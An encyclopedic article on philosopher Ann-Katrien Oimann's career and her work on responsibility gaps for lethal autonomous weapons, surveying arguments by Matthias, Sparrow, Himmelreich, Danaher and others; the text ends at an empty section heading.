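# Ann-Katrien Oimann: career and work on responsibility for military AI

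## Education, doctorate and posts

Ann-Katrien Oimann is a philosopher, also trained in technology law, who studies moral responsibility for the harm that autonomous weapons cause. She is an assistant professor at Tilburg University in the Netherlands, where she works on AI governance and ethics in the Tilburg Institute for Law, Technology, and Society. She is also an affiliated researcher at the two Belgian institutions that awarded her doctorate, KU Leuven and the Royal Military Academy, where Belgium trains its officers. According to Tilburg University, she researches the military use of AI, particularly the ethical and legal frameworks that govern it. Older profiles are out of date, and Europaeum's *Ann-Katrien Oimann* still lists her as a PhD candidate.

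Most of her published work is about whether someone can always fairly be blamed when a weapon that picks its own targets kills people who should not have been killed.

### Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap

Lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) are weapons that, once activated, select and attack human targets without further human intervention. A person decides to switch the weapon on, and usually where and when, but no one chooses which individual it will strike.

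An article on the website of HCSS, a think tank in The Hague, noted that no definition of autonomous weapons had won international acceptance. It quoted the researcher Merel Ekelhof, who defined them as offensive systems that can select and eliminate targets after activation without human control. Esther Chavannes, an analyst at the think tank, also counted "human-supervised" weapons, which operate on their own while people monitor them. The difference matters for blame because a supervisor who could have stopped an attack but did not bears some responsibility for it, while someone who had no means of stopping it may not.

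Many cases of wrongful killing by an autonomous weapon would pose no philosophical problem, because some human acted intentionally or carelessly and is to blame. A commander who sends one into a village to kill the inhabitants is a murderer, and a manufacturer who skips the safety tests to meet a deadline is negligent. In a hard case, the weapon causes wrongful harm although no human acted intentionally or carelessly. For example, the engineers tested the system properly, the commander had good grounds to expect lawful behaviour, and the operator followed the instructions, but the weapon still attacked a group of farmers.

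A responsibility gap is a case in which harm seems to call for blame but nobody could fairly hold any person or machine responsible, even after a perfect investigation. If twenty contractors share the fault and the logs are lost, there is no gap, because somebody is still to blame even if no court will ever establish who.

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), an article about machines that learn. Matthias began from the common view that people are responsible for what they do only if they control it, meaning that they know the relevant facts and can choose among alternatives in light of them. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer specifies what it does, the operator uses it within that specification, and whoever departs from the specification is to blame. This approach fails for a learning machine because its behaviour depends on what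 it has encountered since it left the factory. In a neural network, the learned information is stored in numerical weights that nobody can read as rules. A system that learns by trial and error while in use has to make mistakes. Neither the programmer nor the operator can then predict what the machine will do, so in Matthias's view neither has the control that responsibility requires. Society must either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or accept that the traditional ways of assigning responsibility will not cover them.

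An obvious reply is that anyone who releases a machine knowing it is unpredictable has knowingly taken a risk and can be held responsible for taking it. But that does not by itself make them responsible for the deaths that followed, and much of the later literature, including Oimann's work, is about how much these two responsibilities differ.

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher who works on the ethics of technology, applied the problem to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). In Sparrow's example, an aircraft commanded by an artificial intelligence deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly signalled their surrender. Sparrow stipulated that the machine had its own reasons, such as the burden of guarding prisoners, and was not malfunctioning. If a human pilot had done the same, there would be a war crimes trial. Sparrow asked who should be tried in this case and considered three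 candidates.

The programmers should not be held responsible if they warned the buyer that the system might attack the wrong targets, or if they could not have foreseen its choices. Sparrow compared them to parents, who are not responsible for what their grown children do. The commanding officer seems a better candidate, since officers routinely accept the risk that a shell or missile will go astray. But the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less the officer's order explains the choice, and the less fair it is to punish the officer for it. Sparrow argued that the machine itself could be responsible only if it could be punished, and that punishment requires the ability to suffer. A machine that could suffer in the full sense would have a moral claim on us much like a soldier's, which would remove the main attraction of sending it to war in a soldier's place.

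Sparrow added a premise from the ethics of war, that fighting justly requires that someone can be held to account for the deaths. If nobody can, using the weapon is unethical. This last step turns a problem about blame into an argument against a class of weapons. A critic can reject this step on its own, by accepting that nobody can be held to account but denying that this settles whether to deploy the weapons.

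The argument also depends on a particular kind of machine, one autonomous enough to break the link between an order and a killing but too simple to be a moral agent. Sparrow compared it to child soldiers, who are not fully responsible for what they do and whose commanders do not fully control them. Existing weapons may not fit this description. The Asser Institute (2026), in *AI Is killing autonomously. Time for new rules*, reported that a swarm of ten autonomous drones killed at least two combatants near Bakhmut in Ukraine, probably the first time that autonomous drones had killed people. The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said of an area chosen for attack, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." An operator who launches on those terms knows what will happen. If civilians had been in the area, assigning responsibility would look fairly easy, however the software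 identified its targets.

The same institute reported that a Russian drone steered by an Nvidia chip killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, a researcher there, argues that current international proposals do not settle who is responsible when a weapon operates without a link to a human. Sparrow and Matthias had to invent their examples when they first wrote, but Sparrow now discusses weapons in use. *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), Jacobin's interview with him, starts from the premise that armed forces already use AI to direct weapons with minimal human oversight.

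### From Leuven to the Royal Military Academy

Oimann took her bachelor's and master's degrees in philosophy at KU Leuven, then an LLM there in intellectual property and ICT law. According to Europaeum, she worked mainly on privacy and data protection during the LLM.

The next step was a research project on semi-autonomous weapons, which the Royal Military Academy led from 1 September 2020 to 30 November 2024 with KU Leuven as partner. The academy's *Does the use of semi autonomous weapons influence military ethics* sets out two aims. The ethical aim was to study whether the new weapons change how we understand the responsibility that goes with a military role. The empirical aim was to examine whether a weapon's autonomy affects its human operator's own sense of moral responsibility. These aims differ because people can feel guilty for things that were not their fault, or feel no guilt for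 things that were. Philosophical argument can help with the first aim, but the second needs experiments or interviews with operators.

The academy lists the financing as a "DFR call" and files the project under a domain of the Royal Higher Institute for Defence (RHID), which manages research for the Belgian defence ministry. The armed forces' institutions therefore hosted research into whether anyone would be answerable for the victims of a weapon they might buy. Readers may fairly keep that in mind, though it doesn't show whether the arguments are good.

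Carl Ceulemans of the academy led the project, and the researchers were Oimann, Adriana Salatino and A. Prével, according to the academy's entry for a linked book chapter, *AI in de rechterlijke besluitvorming* ("AI in judicial decision-making", 2021). Oimann published a chapter of her own under the same title in January 2023. In courts, as in the military, an institution considers giving a machine a decision that people expect a human being to make and defend. Also in 2023, she and Lode Lauwaert, a philosopher of technology at KU Leuven, contributed to a general chapter on the ethics of artificial intelligence for a Leuven lecture series on inequality.

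Oimann's doctoral work won the 2022 PhD Dissertation Award in Technoprogressivism while it was still under way. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), an independent think tank, gives the $1,000 award to at most one graduate student a year, and made no award in 2021. The institute interprets "technoprogressivism" loosely, as serious engagement with how new technologies reshape human life. Under the current rules, candidates nominate themselves.

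### The thesis

The institute's list also gives the thesis's working title, which began "The Morality of the Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems" and went on to mention the difficulty of attributing moral responsibility. The finished thesis is titled *Moral Responsibility and Control in Autonomous Warfare* (2025), and its subtitle names the responsibility gap as the subject. The new title replaces the morality of using the weapons with control. That fits the debate, since Matthias's argument depends on the claim that nobody has enough control over a learning machine. It also fits the articles Oimann published while working on the thesis: a 2023 survey of the debate, joint papers with Fabio Tollon and Lauwaert on what responsibility is, and two articles on whether military commanders can answer for what such weapons do.

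KU Leuven and the academy awarded the doctorate as a joint degree on 9 January 2025. Ceulemans and Lauwaert, one from each institution, were the promotors, the Belgian term for main supervisors. Stefan Rummens, a political philosopher at KU Leuven, was co-promotor. Ceulemans also headed the project from which the thesis came.

### Defence, NATO and Tilburg

After her doctorate, Oimann worked for the Belgian Ministry of Defence before taking up the post at Tilburg. Her slides dated December 2025 list only her Belgian military and KU Leuven addresses, which suggests that she moved to Tilburg in 2026.

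According to Tilburg University, she also occasionally advises on defence AI and has helped to represent Belgium on NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board. The board's tasks include a certification standard for responsible military AI, which developers or armed forces could use to show that a system meets agreed principles. In 2022 and 2023, she took part in the Europaeum Scholars Programme, a two-year training scheme in European policy, leadership and international politics.

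Oimann's clearest public statement of her position on the weapons themselves is in those slides, *Ethical dimensions of LAWS* (2025). She separates law, which helps to answer "may I", from ethics, which helps to answer "should I", and then goes through the promised benefits. Supporters expect autonomous weapons to be faster and more accurate and to reach places soldiers cannot. They also expect fewer civilian casualties, less danger to their own troops, and savings in money and personnel. Next to the moral benefits, Oimann puts the Brereton Report, the Australian inquiry into war crimes by that country's forces in Afghanistan between 2005 and 2016. Her point is presumably that comparisons with human soldiers shouldn't assume that soldiers always behave well.

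She did not endorse the benefits, though. She wrote that there are no clear empirical data on how efficient autonomous systems are, and that academics are divided. Defenders of the weapons complain that critics compare them with ideal fighters in ideal situations rather than with ordinary soldiers and the other ways of killing people in war. Critics answer that the defenders idealise the technology and forget that states and companies may field it too soon. Both complaints could be right, and without clear data neither side can show that the weapons actually perform better or worse than ordinary soldiers.

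Her list of problems is longer. Some arise with AI in any field, such as biased data, opaque outputs and the difficulty of verifying that a system works. Another is brittleness, for which she cited a 2018 paper by Eykholt and colleagues, who made image classifiers misread road signs by putting stickers on them. An enemy has reason to look for a similar way to fool a weapon. Other problems are specific to war, where a system must distinguish combatants from civilians, judge whether the expected civilian harm is out of proportion to the military gain, and respect human dignity.

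She argued that autonomous systems not only raise the question of who is to blame when something goes wrong, but also change how people act and how they see themselves as responsible agents. She described two dangers. People may offload responsibility onto the machine and disengage morally from what it does, or they may feel more responsible than they should. She linked the second danger to moral injury, the lasting distress of someone who believes they have taken part in a serious wrong. Philosophers have written much more about the first danger than the second. In hard cases, it may be common for a blameless operator to be unable to live with the outcome. Psychologists would have to establish how common this is, and the slides give no figures.

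### Publications since the doctorate

Oimann has kept working on the responsibility gap. In November 2025 she gave a talk at the academy called *The Morality of the Use of LAWS*, a title close to her old working title. She proposed to map the main positions and find ways to make the discussion more coherent. She described the gap in slightly weaker terms than the classic account, saying that no human agent can be "fully" accountable for the harm. This would still allow several people to be held partly responsible, which Matthias and Sparrow would not have counted as a solution.

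Oimann and Salatino (2026) write about the spread of military AI into tasks that call for ethical judgement, and single out systems that armies already have for helping people decide on targets. A human remains in the chain, so formally there is always someone to blame. But an officer who approves a recommended target may be only nominally in charge of a decision that the software has in effect already made. This problem resembles what Oimann called automation bias in her slides, in which people trust a machine's output too much or too little and lose the habit of hesitating. She thinks hesitation can be useful.

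Oimann also co-wrote a recent article that is not about weapons. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) tests the three arguments its authors considered most popular, outside academic journals, against the view that AI could threaten humanity's survival. One is that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way, and another is that people would have many chances to step in before a catastrophe. The article restates each argument as premises and a conclusion so that it can be tested. Oimann is the fifth of seven authors, and the Royal Military Academy lists the final version in the March 2026 issue of *Ethics and Information Technology*.

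They deliberately avoided attributing any reconstruction to a particular critic, and said that it did not matter for their purpose whether anyone held every part of one. This keeps the discussion from becoming about individual critics, but it also allows a real sceptic to reply that the argument being examined was never quite the one they held.

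## The 2023 survey of the responsibility gap debate

In *The Responsibility Gap and LAWS*, Oimann (2023) mapped the positions that philosophers and lawyers had taken on responsibility gaps over almost two decades of debate. They had often meant different things by the term. She sorted their positions by three questions: whether such gaps exist, whether they are a new moral problem, and whether anyone can close them. She also took sides in the survey, arguing that some who deny the gap misunderstand what it is and that the usual proposals for closing it don't work.

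### Why these weapons cause alarm

Armies have long used automatic weapons without much controversy, so Oimann starts by asking what is different about LAWS, and names four factors. The machine decides to attack a target, whereas most military autonomy has so far been for tasks such as navigation, logistics and surveillance. It can search for targets instead of waiting for an incoming threat. Its purpose is to kill people, whereas most automatic weapons aim at objects and kill people only as a side effect. Finally, it uses machine learning, so its behaviour comes partly from data and experience rather than from rules written by a programmer. According to Oimann, no single factor causes much concern, nor do most combinations of two or three.

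The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun in the demilitarised zone between the two Koreas. It can detect and shoot people, in theory without human intervention, although it is unclear whether it alerts an operator first. But it covers one fixed area and is meant to fire on whatever enters. Israel's Iron Dome destroys incoming rockets and shells without waiting for a human decision, but it is defensive and targets objects. The Kargu-2, a drone that circles until its software finds something to attack, combines all four factors. UN experts reported that one may have hunted down retreating soldiers in Libya with no data link to an operator.

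The sentry gun fits the list of four factors less well than Iron Dome does. It causes little concern mainly because of its location, since a gun that fires on everyone in a closed zone doesn't have to tell a soldier from a farmer. Location is not one of the factors, but Oimann uses it to explain why such systems have much more difficulty in a city or village than at sea or in the air. The difficulty is greatest when enemies wear no distinctive signs and the system must infer who they are from their behaviour.

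Since then, Ukrainian investigators have examined the Russian drone that killed three people at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. They believe that an operator programmed its destination and left it to pick the final target, such as a propane tank, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of a New York Times report. Activists cited in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) say that armed forces have so far used drones that strike independently only in select instances. In November 2026 a UN review conference agreed to "elaborate" an instrument on autonomous weapons by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules, after Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026) reported this in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, in an advocacy group's newsletter.

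The Zaporizhzhia drone is a difficult case for the third factor. It killed three people, but if its software was looking for propane tanks, it was a weapon against objects. Offensive use and lethal purpose make mistakes more likely to be terrible, but they have little to do with whether anyone is to blame. If a purely defensive system had learned its own rules and shot down an airliner by mistake, it would be just as hard to say who was responsible. The factors that matter for the responsibility gap are the first and the last, autonomy in targeting and machine learning.

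### Whether the gap exists

Oimann traces this disagreement to three sources, and the most important is that the authors have different responsibilities in mind. People can be responsible for designing, producing, spreading, deploying or using a weapon. With ordinary weapons, either the developers or the users (including operators, commanders and political authorities) answer for the harm. Matthias thought this division would fail for machines that keep learning.

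On Oimann's reading, those who believe in the gap worry that no individual user has moral outcome responsibility, meaning backward-looking responsibility for what actually happened rather than for designing or deploying the system. She uses this narrow definition against two groups of critics. Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer hold that we can always hold responsible those who risked the harm or made some minimal causal contribution to it. Dante Marino and Guglielmo Tamburrini point to the duties that computer scientists, engineers and organisations had beforehand. She replies that both groups overlook which kind of responsibility is at issue. An engineer's responsibility for a design cannot replace a user's responsibility for the deaths, just as a manufacturer's responsibility for the safety of a gun does not cancel the responsibility of the person who fires it.

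She adds that LAWS blur the line between developers and users, because developers now make some of the targeting decisions that only users once made. For example, whoever chose the kinds of object the Zaporizhzhia drone would learn to recognise had already partly decided what to hit. Developers may therefore be responsible for use as well as design. Oimann objects that the critics never explain how a developer in this position becomes responsible for a particular bad outcome.

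The second source is confusion with the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a harm that it is unclear how to allocate responsibility for it. Some authors say that LAWS create gaps because so many people build and run them. Oimann disagrees, arguing that responsibility is not a fixed quantity that shrinks as more people share it. She also denies that the problem is only a lack of information. Even if we knew exactly what each person had contributed, it could still seem unfair to blame any one of them for what they did together. The group would then still be responsible, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody is.

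This distinction is questionable because Oimann defines the gap as a lack of *individual* responsibility. If a group is responsible but none of its members is, that would also be a gap by her definition. She could drop the word "individual", but then she would need to explain why an army or a state can't be the responsible party when its weapons kill the wrong people. She also sets aside the dispute over whether groups can be moral agents. If they can't, there is no responsible party in a many-hands case either.

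The third source is the choice of analogy. Authors who deny the gap tend to treat LAWS as tools whose decisions are delayed human decisions. The lawyer Marco Sassòli calls weapons objects and soldiers subjects, and sees no continuum between them. On this view, a civilian death from an autonomous weapon raises the same questions as one from a conventional weapon. Authors who accept the gap compare LAWS to soldiers, who receive a goal and work out for themselves how to reach it. For them, the machine replaces the person who used the weapon. Oimann holds that LAWS are more than tools but are not moral agents. This produces a gap, because the user would be responsible if LAWS were tools, and LAWS themselves would be responsible if they were moral agents.

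### Whether it is a new moral problem

Patrick Taylor Smith accepts that LAWS may act in ways that commanders did not order and could not have anticipated. But he argues that human soldiers do this too, and that wars routinely produce deaths for which nobody is held responsible. Dan Saxon similarly argues that we already tolerate gaps in accountability for other complex weapons.

This is a good argument against banning LAWS because of the gap alone while keeping the rest of the arsenal. It does not show that the gap is harmless, because an old problem can still be serious, and an army that replaced many of its soldiers with LAWS might make it much more common. And when a human soldier kills the wrong person, the soldier is usually to blame, so Smith needs cases in which the soldier is blameless too.

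Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller compare these deaths to accidents with ordinary technology, such as a bridge collapse. Engineers must design a bridge to a minimum level of reliability, which Simpson and Müller call the tolerance level. Contractors must build it to that standard, and drivers must respect the weight limit. If the bridge falls because the engineers forgot about changes in temperature, or because a lorry was too heavy, somebody is responsible. But if it falls in a once-in-a-century storm, after the responsible people had decided that building for such a storm would cost too much, people may die without anyone being responsible. In the same way, if everyone took the necessary precautions and an autonomous weapon still killed the wrong people, it was an accident. Köhler, in a separate article, makes the comparison with police dogs and racehorses, which can injure someone even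 though their handlers took every care. John Danaher goes further and argues that we should sometimes welcome responsibility gaps and leave a choice to a machine without trying to settle who answers for it.

Oimann comments that the accident view explains the whole gap away. This is true but isn't an objection, and she leaves the objections to a footnote that refers readers to other authors. There are at least two. First, engineers can estimate the chance of a great storm from weather records, but a learning weapon needs a large amount of accurate data about each kind of environment it enters, so nobody may know how reliable it will be in a particular village. Second, the people who drive over a cheaper bridge get something in return for the risk, while the villagers under a drone usually don't. These objections make it harder to set an acceptable tolerance level for a weapon than for a bridge,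 but they don't show that every death beyond a properly set level must be somebody's fault.

### Whether anyone can close it

Some authors treat the gap as a technical problem. If engineers could open the black box and trace every cause and effect, investigators would know whom to blame. Saxon thinks the recording systems on autonomous drones may eventually make it easier to establish individual criminal responsibility. He may well be right, since a complete log would often be better evidence than soldiers' memories of combat.

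Oimann objects that investigators can use a log to identify causes but not to settle who deserves blame. In ordinary hierarchies, she notes, an officer who leaves some decisions to subordinates has a weaker causal link to the result but remains responsible. The gap therefore can't come from a weak causal link, and tracing the link can't close it. This objection is convincing against records that investigators read afterwards, but less so against explanations that a commander could have before an attack. Later in the article, she accepts that a commander can be fairly blamed only if they knew, or ought to have known, what the action might lead to. Software that showed the commander how the weapon was likely to behave could supply some of that knowledge, and would then matter for blame as well as for causation.

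Other proposals are practical and mostly legal arrangements. A state could compensate people for any harm its weapons cause, or a court could apply strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Under Champagne and Tonkens's "blank check" proposal, a person gives informed consent in advance to being responsible for what a military robot does. The case for such schemes is strongest when nobody acted badly, because a search for a culprit would then go on for years and find no one, while the victims could already have been compensated.

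Oimann answers that agreements about who pays cannot satisfy the victims' resentment. She draws on Danaher's idea of a retribution gap, which arises when people want to punish someone but find no suitable target. Danaher starts from evidence that people look for someone to punish when they see a morally harmful outcome, and argues that as robots do more, people will more often find nobody suitable. Oimann thinks compensation is not enough because a thorough solution has to make retribution possible.

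This is her weakest objection. People's desire to punish someone does not show that anyone deserves it. The parents of a child who died in the bridge collapse might also want somebody to go to prison, and if Simpson and Müller are right, the parents would be mistaken. She also groups the blank check with ordinary compensation schemes, although the volunteer offers to take the blame as well as pay. A person probably cannot become blameworthy just by agreeing to take the blame, but the proposal needs a separate answer.

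One possibility is that the machine deserves punishment when no human does. Lagioia and Sartor argue that certain AI systems could satisfy even the mental element of a crime. Hellström ties responsibility to autonomous power, so a system that decides more is responsible for more. Psychologists have found that people assign more responsibility to more autonomous robots. Daniel Tigard suggests that we might punish machines by restricting where they operate or rewriting faulty code.

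Oimann rejects this as untrue of present technology, because the original software and the hardware still limit what a system can decide. But she concedes that weapons and soldiers may be closer than we tend to think, and cites Ekelhof's study of an F-16 attack on a military base with GPS-guided bombs. Other air force staff plan the mission in detail and validate the target before take-off. The pilot flies to the area from which the bomb can reach the target, enters the coordinates and presses the release switch when the computer suggests. The pilot doesn't need to see the target and would not normally decide alone to attack it.

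The F-16 example shows that an air force can take most of the targeting decision away from the pilot without creating a gap, because the people who chose and approved the target can still answer for it. The example is less informative about LAWS, because there may be no one who chose or approved the individual target. In *Collective Moral Responsibility, Institutionalisation and Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems (LAWS)*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues more directly against blaming the machine. In his view, AI systems have no intentions, only functional states like those of the human immune system, which responds to what it detects without intending anything. If so, rewriting a weapon's code only repairs it, which gives victims who want retribution no reason to be satisfied.

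Sven Nyholm thinks a military robot collaborates with people, under their supervision and authority, rather than acting alone. He compares it to a child who gardens at a parent's initiative while the parent checks that the child does it properly. The child may do most of the work, but the parent started it and is in charge. Humans likewise start and supervise what the robot does, and if it behaved badly they would change the software or stop using it. Nyholm's proposal has the advantage of matching how armies already work, with responsibility passing up the chain of command.

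Oimann replies that a position in a hierarchy is not enough to make blame fair. Commanders train their soldiers, whereas the behaviour of LAWS depends largely on people far from the battlefield. A commander who could not have foreseen an attack might be blamed simply for holding the post. She raises the same worry about command responsibility, the legal doctrine that makes superiors liable for subordinates' crimes that they failed to prevent or punish. The gardening example has a weakness she doesn't mention. The parent can step in before the child digs up the roses, but changing the software after a massacre can only affect later attacks. Nyholm's view is much more plausible for weapons whose supervisors have the time and means to intervene.

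She does not offer a solution of her own. She concludes that if we accept that the gap exists in the narrow sense, it is not easy to close. A thorough solution would have to recognise that the problem is moral as well as factual, and reflect how autonomous the weapons are becoming, without treating them as people or excusing every human involved.

### The narrow definition

Almost every word of Oimann's definition excludes a candidate for responsibility. "Individual" excludes the army, "moral" excludes a party that only pays, and "outcome" excludes an engineer who answers only for an earlier decision. With so many candidates excluded, few solutions succeed, and a critic could fairly suspect that she has built the gap into the definition.

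She has a good reply. When a human soldier murders a group of farmers, somebody is responsible for the deaths themselves, not just for a decision made months earlier. If the farmers' families ask who is to blame and learn only that the manufacturer followed the test protocol, nobody has answered their question. The narrow definition identifies what they are missing. But Simpson and Müller deny that there ought to be someone to blame in a hard case, where nobody acted intentionally or carelessly, and the definition can't show that they are wrong.

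Her charge that critics overlook the relevant responsibility fits Marino and Tamburrini, who begin with duties people had beforehand, but it fits Köhler, Roughley and Sauer badly, at least as she reports them. A commander who risks harm by activating a weapon is a user, and the claim that this commander is responsible for the resulting deaths concerns outcomes.

Miller makes a claim of this kind in a policy note for an international commission on military AI launched by the Dutch government. He holds that there is no moral responsibility gap, even if there is a legal one. In his view, politicians and commanders who deployed a weapon that they knew, or should have known, was unpredictable are morally responsible if unjust harm results. Designers, manufacturers and operators who had the same information share that responsibility. He still considers lethal weapons that no human supervises unacceptable,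 partly because they are inconsistent with meaningful human control.

Miller is writing about users and actual harm, so Oimann could not easily accuse him of changing the subject. The word "individual" doesn't exclude his view either, because he understands collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which the members of a group bear. In his example of a drone strike on a terrorist who is planting a bomb, the soldier who reports the man, the crew members who analyse the video, the commander who gives the order and the operator who fires are jointly responsible for killing him.

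In that example, though, everyone is dealing with the same man, and the crew works out what he is doing before anyone fires. With LAWS, nobody makes that judgement about the person who dies. The people involved know only that the weapon may at some point attack the wrong target. If that risk was unreasonable, they were careless, and Oimann would blame them too. If it was reasonable, Miller has to blame them for taking a justified risk that turned out badly, which seems unfair. He could mean "responsible" in a weaker sense, in which they owe the victims an explanation and amends but don't deserve punishment. That would not give Oimann the retribution she asks for.

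A responsibility gap therefore requires a reasonable risk, a wrongful death and a justified demand to blame someone for the death. The first two are easy to imagine together. For the third, Oimann relies mainly on Danaher's evidence about what people want, which doesn't show that the demand is justified, because people can want to blame someone when nobody is to blame.

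## Two joint works on what responsibility means

In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology: Old Wine in New Bottles?* (2024), Oimann and Fabio Tollon, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, argue that an older disagreement about what responsibility is lies behind much of the debate about responsibility gaps. Some philosophers think nobody can explain what it is to be responsible without describing how people react to one another. The objection that wanting to blame someone does not make anyone blameworthy assumes, by contrast, that responsibility can be separated from these reactions.

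### Strawson's reversal

In 1962 the British philosopher P. F. Strawson published "Freedom and Resentment", an essay on free will. Philosophers had commonly assumed that people may be blamed only if they are already responsible, which requires some capacity such as the ability to have acted otherwise. On this view, if nobody has that capacity, all blame is a mistake. Strawson started instead from what he called reactive attitudes, such as resentment, gratitude and forgiveness, which people feel towards those they treat as participants in a relationship. He contrasted these with an objective attitude, which excludes holding the other person responsible. *Reactive Attitudes in Human-AI Encounters*, a study of people's feelings towards AI companions, quotes his description of someone seen this way: "though you may fight him, you cannot quarrel with him".

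Strawson is commonly read as reversing the order of explanation by claiming that our practice of holding people responsible makes them responsible. Oimann and Tollon concede in a note that he never explicitly said so and that some scholars dispute the reading. Their argument doesn't depend on this reading, because later philosophers have defended both positions.

On the response-independent view, whether someone is responsible depends on facts such as their control and knowledge. Those facts settle whether blame is appropriate, and resentment is at best a good guide to them. The response-dependent view instead explains being responsible in terms of holding responsible, so someone is responsible because reactions such as resentment toward them are fitting.

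Suppose most people in a society began to hold young children morally responsible. A response-independent theorist can easily explain why this is a mistake, since young children lack the capacities that responsibility requires. A response-dependent theorist can't simply appeal to those capacities, because on this view the capacities matter only through our reactions. If responsibility depended only on whom people typically blame, the children would become responsible.

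The usual solution is to require that the reaction be fitting, meaning that there is a reason of the right kind to feel it towards its object. Oimann and Tollon give the example of someone who mistakes a long, brown piece of wood in the water for a snake. The person's fear is rational given that belief, but it isn't fitting, because there is no snake. Similarly, a whole society could be sincerely angry at its toddlers without the anger being fitting.

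But snakes are dangerous whatever anyone feels about them, and it is less clear what makes anger at a toddler unfitting. If the reason is that the toddler lacks understanding, capacities seem to determine who is responsible after all. If the reason is how the community reacts in other cases, responsibility still depends on a popular vote, though a more complicated one. A defender could compare responsibility to humour. People can be wrong about whether a particular joke is funny, but nothing would be funny if nobody had a sense of humour. This position is coherent, but it gives little guidance in hard cases, where people disagree about which reactions are fitting.

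Mistaken practices also occur in real life. *Who is responsible?* (2025), a paper about robot errors and blame, cites Kate Manne's point that reactive attitudes often follow imbalances of power and keep vulnerable groups in line. If everyone in an army found it natural to resent the most junior operator, that would not make the operator responsible.

### Sorting seven authors

Oimann and Tollon apply the distinction to seven authors whose papers are frequently cited, classifying them by their wording. Those who base responsibility on capacities such as autonomy or control count as response-independent, while those who base it on practices that change over time count as response-dependent.

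Robert Sparrow and Heather Roff believe the responsibility gap exists and hold a response-independent view. One sign of this in Sparrow's work is that he excuses programmers because he thinks it would be wrong to blame them for "outcomes that they could neither control nor predict", without asking whether the victims would resent them.

Daniel Tigard and Mark Coeckelbergh reject the responsibility gap and hold a response-dependent view. Tigard says he is following Strawson, and calls responsibility "a dynamic enterprise". People can hold one another responsible in several ways, such as by demanding an explanation, so he sees no single gap that technology could open.

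According to Oimann and Tollon, John Danaher, Steven Kraaijeveld and Johannes Himmelreich also reject the gap but hold a response-independent view. Of the three, only Himmelreich makes an argument specifically about weapons.

### Controlling the risk

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) accepts for the sake of argument that responsibility requires control, and asks what a commander controls. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if they can give an order such that the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations where they give it, and in none where they don't.

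A commander who orders a reliable weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time therefore controls that bombing. A commander who sends the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets doesn't control whether it bombs a particular column of soldiers, because in a similar situation it might have attacked another target or none. But this commander controls a broader outcome, in which the weapon is in the field and may or may not bomb something. Himmelreich concludes that the commander controls the risk of harm, though not the harm itself.

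Himmelreich compares the commander to a killer who has two victims and a machine that kills one of them at random. The killer doesn't control which victim dies but is plainly responsible. Since killers have bad intentions and commanders may not, he adds the case of a mountain rescue commander who orders a dangerous rescue in which the climber and a ranger both die. The commander must answer for taking the risk, even if nobody should blame them.

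This is a weaker kind of control than it sounds. The broader outcome includes the possibility that the weapon returns without firing, so controlling it amounts to controlling whether to launch the weapon, and Sparrow never denied that the commander controls that. Himmelreich also denies that the commander is responsible for the particular bombing, so he leaves the gap open by the definition in Oimann's 2023 survey. He would reply that a commander who has to explain the decision, and perhaps apologise, is responsible in a serious sense.

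Oimann and Tollon classify Himmelreich's view as response-independent because he states that when an agent is responsible, others are justified in holding that agent responsible. He may well lean towards that view, but the statement doesn't commit him to it. A response-dependent theorist could accept it too, because the dispute is about whether being responsible explains why it is justified to hold someone responsible, or the reverse. On the same page, Himmelreich says he remains "largely neutral" between analyses of what moral responsibility is.

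### Two doubtful labels

Danaher is a borderline case, as Oimann and Tollon partly admit. His account seems response-dependent at first, because it starts from psychological evidence about the desire to punish. They decide otherwise because of a passage in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* in which he writes that blame usually depends on whether the agent has "the right capacities" and exercised them. That passage is good evidence about his view of responsibility, but the claim that he rejects the responsibility gap is much harder to defend. The same article argues that robots lack the capacities for blame and that their makers will often be too far removed from what the robots do, which is more or less the responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon reply that people's desire for retribution would remain even if someone bridged the responsibility gap. This shows that the two gaps are different,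 but Danaher could still think that both exist. His later paper, *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), argues for sometimes welcoming responsibility gaps, which assumes that they can exist.

He would fit more easily into Cindy Friedman's scheme in *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*. She distinguishes between people who doubt that the gaps exist, people who accept that they exist but aren't very concerned, and people who accept that they exist and worry about them.

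In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)* (2019), Kraaijeveld replies to Danaher by questioning the desire for retribution itself. He borrows Isaac Wiegman's evolutionary argument that anger is poor evidence that punishment has value in itself. Anger makes punishment seem worthwhile apart from its results, but humans evolved to feel it because punishing had useful results, such as deterrence. Kraaijeveld allows that some other argument might justify retribution.

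Kraaijeveld's example is the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom a self-driving Uber car struck in Arizona in 2018. People near Phoenix later threw rocks at self-driving vans and slashed their tyres, but the vans belonged to Waymo, a company that had nothing to do with the accident. He can't be sure that a desire for retribution drove the attacks, but thinks they illustrate the danger. He recommends that people train themselves with if-then plans. If they hear that a robot has caused harm and can find nobody to blame, they should practise thinking that retribution is not the right response. Oimann's critics could use this argument against her demand, in the survey, that a solution make retribution possible.

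Kraaijeveld calls such self-training "ecological control". Oimann and Tollon treat it as the capacity that determines who is responsible. This seems to be a misreading, because Kraaijeveld means the control that angry onlookers have over their own intuitions. He also assumes that in some cases there is nobody to blame, and doubts only the retribution gap, so he too is a poor example of someone who rejects the responsibility gap.

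### The combination nobody holds

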